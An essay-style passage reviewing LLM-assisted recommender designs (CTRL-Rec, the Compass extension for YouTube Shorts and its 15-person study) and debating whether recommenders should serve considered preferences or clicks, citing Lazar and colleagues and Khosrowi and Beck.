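Survey-trained ranking applies a few people's answers to everyone, but a system can also start from what one person says she wants. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) does this with written requests. A language model uses the user's request to simulate whether she would approve of various items. A smaller model learns to imitate these judgments, and the system adds its predictions to the usual ranking signals. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a social network for film fans, the method increased users' sense of control and satisfaction without reducing engagement. However, the language model bases its judgments on the request, so a poor request limits how good they can be.

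*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, meant to improve the requests by prompting people to think about them while they browse. If Lena asked for more choral music, the extension would write a short description of what that covers and occasionally ask whether a borderline video, perhaps a gospel concert, should count. If she disliked a crash clip after watching several, it would suggest a preference for avoiding such clips. It would also summarise what she had been watching from time to time.

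When fewer than 6% of her videos over 48 hours match something she asked to see, the extension searches for suitable videos and watches and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube recommends more like them. If that is too slow, it inserts videos into the feed directly. It also removes videos that match a topic she wants to avoid.

The researchers tested Compass with 15 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, whom they found through personal contacts and paid $80 each. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a version that also let them write preferences and adjusted the feed once for each new request, but it gave no prompts and made further adjustments only when they pressed a button. The researchers asked participants to complete up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

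| Result | Full system | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed matching a requested topic | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on requested topics | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

People with the full system also felt significantly more in control of their feeds. One person in the comparison group forgot that the system existed. The full-system group gave higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent, but in such a small study those differences could be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they saw of the content they had asked to avoid.

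The feed results are better evidence about automation than about reflection. The full system ran its background viewing an average of 21.5 times per person, compared with 5.9 in the other group, and it alone could insert videos. Its feeds matched people's requests well from the beginning, before people had made many changes. Some changes may also have broadened a topic, so that more videos counted as a match. Still, requested videos took up a larger share of people's time than of their feeds, so people didn't just ask for worthy videos and skip them.

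The usability scores suggest that the prompts weren't much of a nuisance, and participants rejected fewer of them as the study went on. But the eight participants made 92 changes in total. Even if they all completed their full two and a half hours, that is one change per person about every 13 minutes on average. Someone who opens the app to unwind after work may not be willing to make changes as often as paid volunteers did in a ten-day study, even though the volunteers made most of them without leaving the feed.

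A prompt also tends to make people think about whatever is on the screen. Participants mostly wrote preferences about topics and, as Barua and colleagues note, said less about variety, pace or compulsive use. YouTube's records would also now include choral videos that Lena "watched" and "liked" in a tab she never looked at, and these false records could affect recommendations to other people with similar histories.

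### Whether satisfying preferences is the right aim

All these methods assume that what people want on reflection should matter more than what they click on. Lazar and colleagues call these wants considered preferences and argue that clicks are often a poor guide to them. Someone may read another angry thread because she underestimates how a year of such threads will affect her, because she sees nothing better on the page, or because she gives in to a passing impulse.

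They add that some things people care about never appear as a choice. A person may want public debate to be fair and well informed, but she can't express that by choosing among posts. If each user gets whatever holds her attention, everyone may end up with a public conversation that most of them would have rejected in advance. Lazar and colleagues propose recommenders built on language models that keep a written account of each person's preferences and values, which she could read and correct. They admit that asking people for more input is a burden with no easy solution, and that language models haven't yet been shown to represent one person's values stably over time.

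The best reply is that considered preferences are the right target, but a company probably can't infer them accurately. Clicks record what Lena did, whereas any estimate of her considered preferences is a guess about what she would do in conditions that never occur. Suppose clicks agree with her considered preferences in 85 of her 100 choices a week, and a model of those preferences gets 80 right. Switching to the model would serve her worse, even though it aims at the better target. If the people whose answers train the model are unusually earnest, it may also push everyone else away from harmless fun.

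That is a good argument against replacing clicks everywhere, but replacing them in some situations could still help. Suppose 20 of the 100 choices happen late at night, and clicks are right about only 8 of those, while the other model would be right about 16. Using the other model for just those 20 choices would raise the total from 85 to 93. The case for considered preferences is therefore strongest where people's impulses are known to conflict with their wishes, and finding those situations requires asking people.

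In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question a more basic claim, common among researchers, that recommenders estimate people's preferences and use them to recommend good items. This claim justifies the systems by their effect on welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, and assumes that satisfying someone's preferences is what makes an outcome good for them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. In their view, it relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted, and it may lack real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

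The usual account infers preferences from choices, and welfare from preferences. The first inference fails for Lena's fourth crash compilation, because she was asleep. The second can fail even when a preference is sincere. If she prefers one physiotherapist's videos because she believes his advice, and the advice is bad for her father's knee, a system that keeps recommending them satisfies her preference without helping either of them. Better surveys help with the first inference but don't settle the second. A company that chooses between asking "was it worth your time?" and "will you come back?" is already taking a position on how preferences relate to welfare.

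A defender of recommender systems can answer that the systems don't need a theory of welfare. A librarian can help someone find a detective novel without first establishing that it will improve their life. She respects the reader's right to choose, and the reader is better off with her help than with a million unsorted books. Similarly, almost anyone would prefer Netflix's recommendations to a random selection from its catalogue.

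This is a reasonable defence of a search box, and of a home page that responds to its user's corrections. It is weaker for autoplay, which starts another video unasked, and for a feed that keeps returning to subjects someone has tried to remove. It also doesn't support the claim Khosrowi and Beck attack. Even if a video service respects people's choices, the hours they watch don't prove that their lives are going better, any more than the number of books borrowed from a library proves that about its readers.
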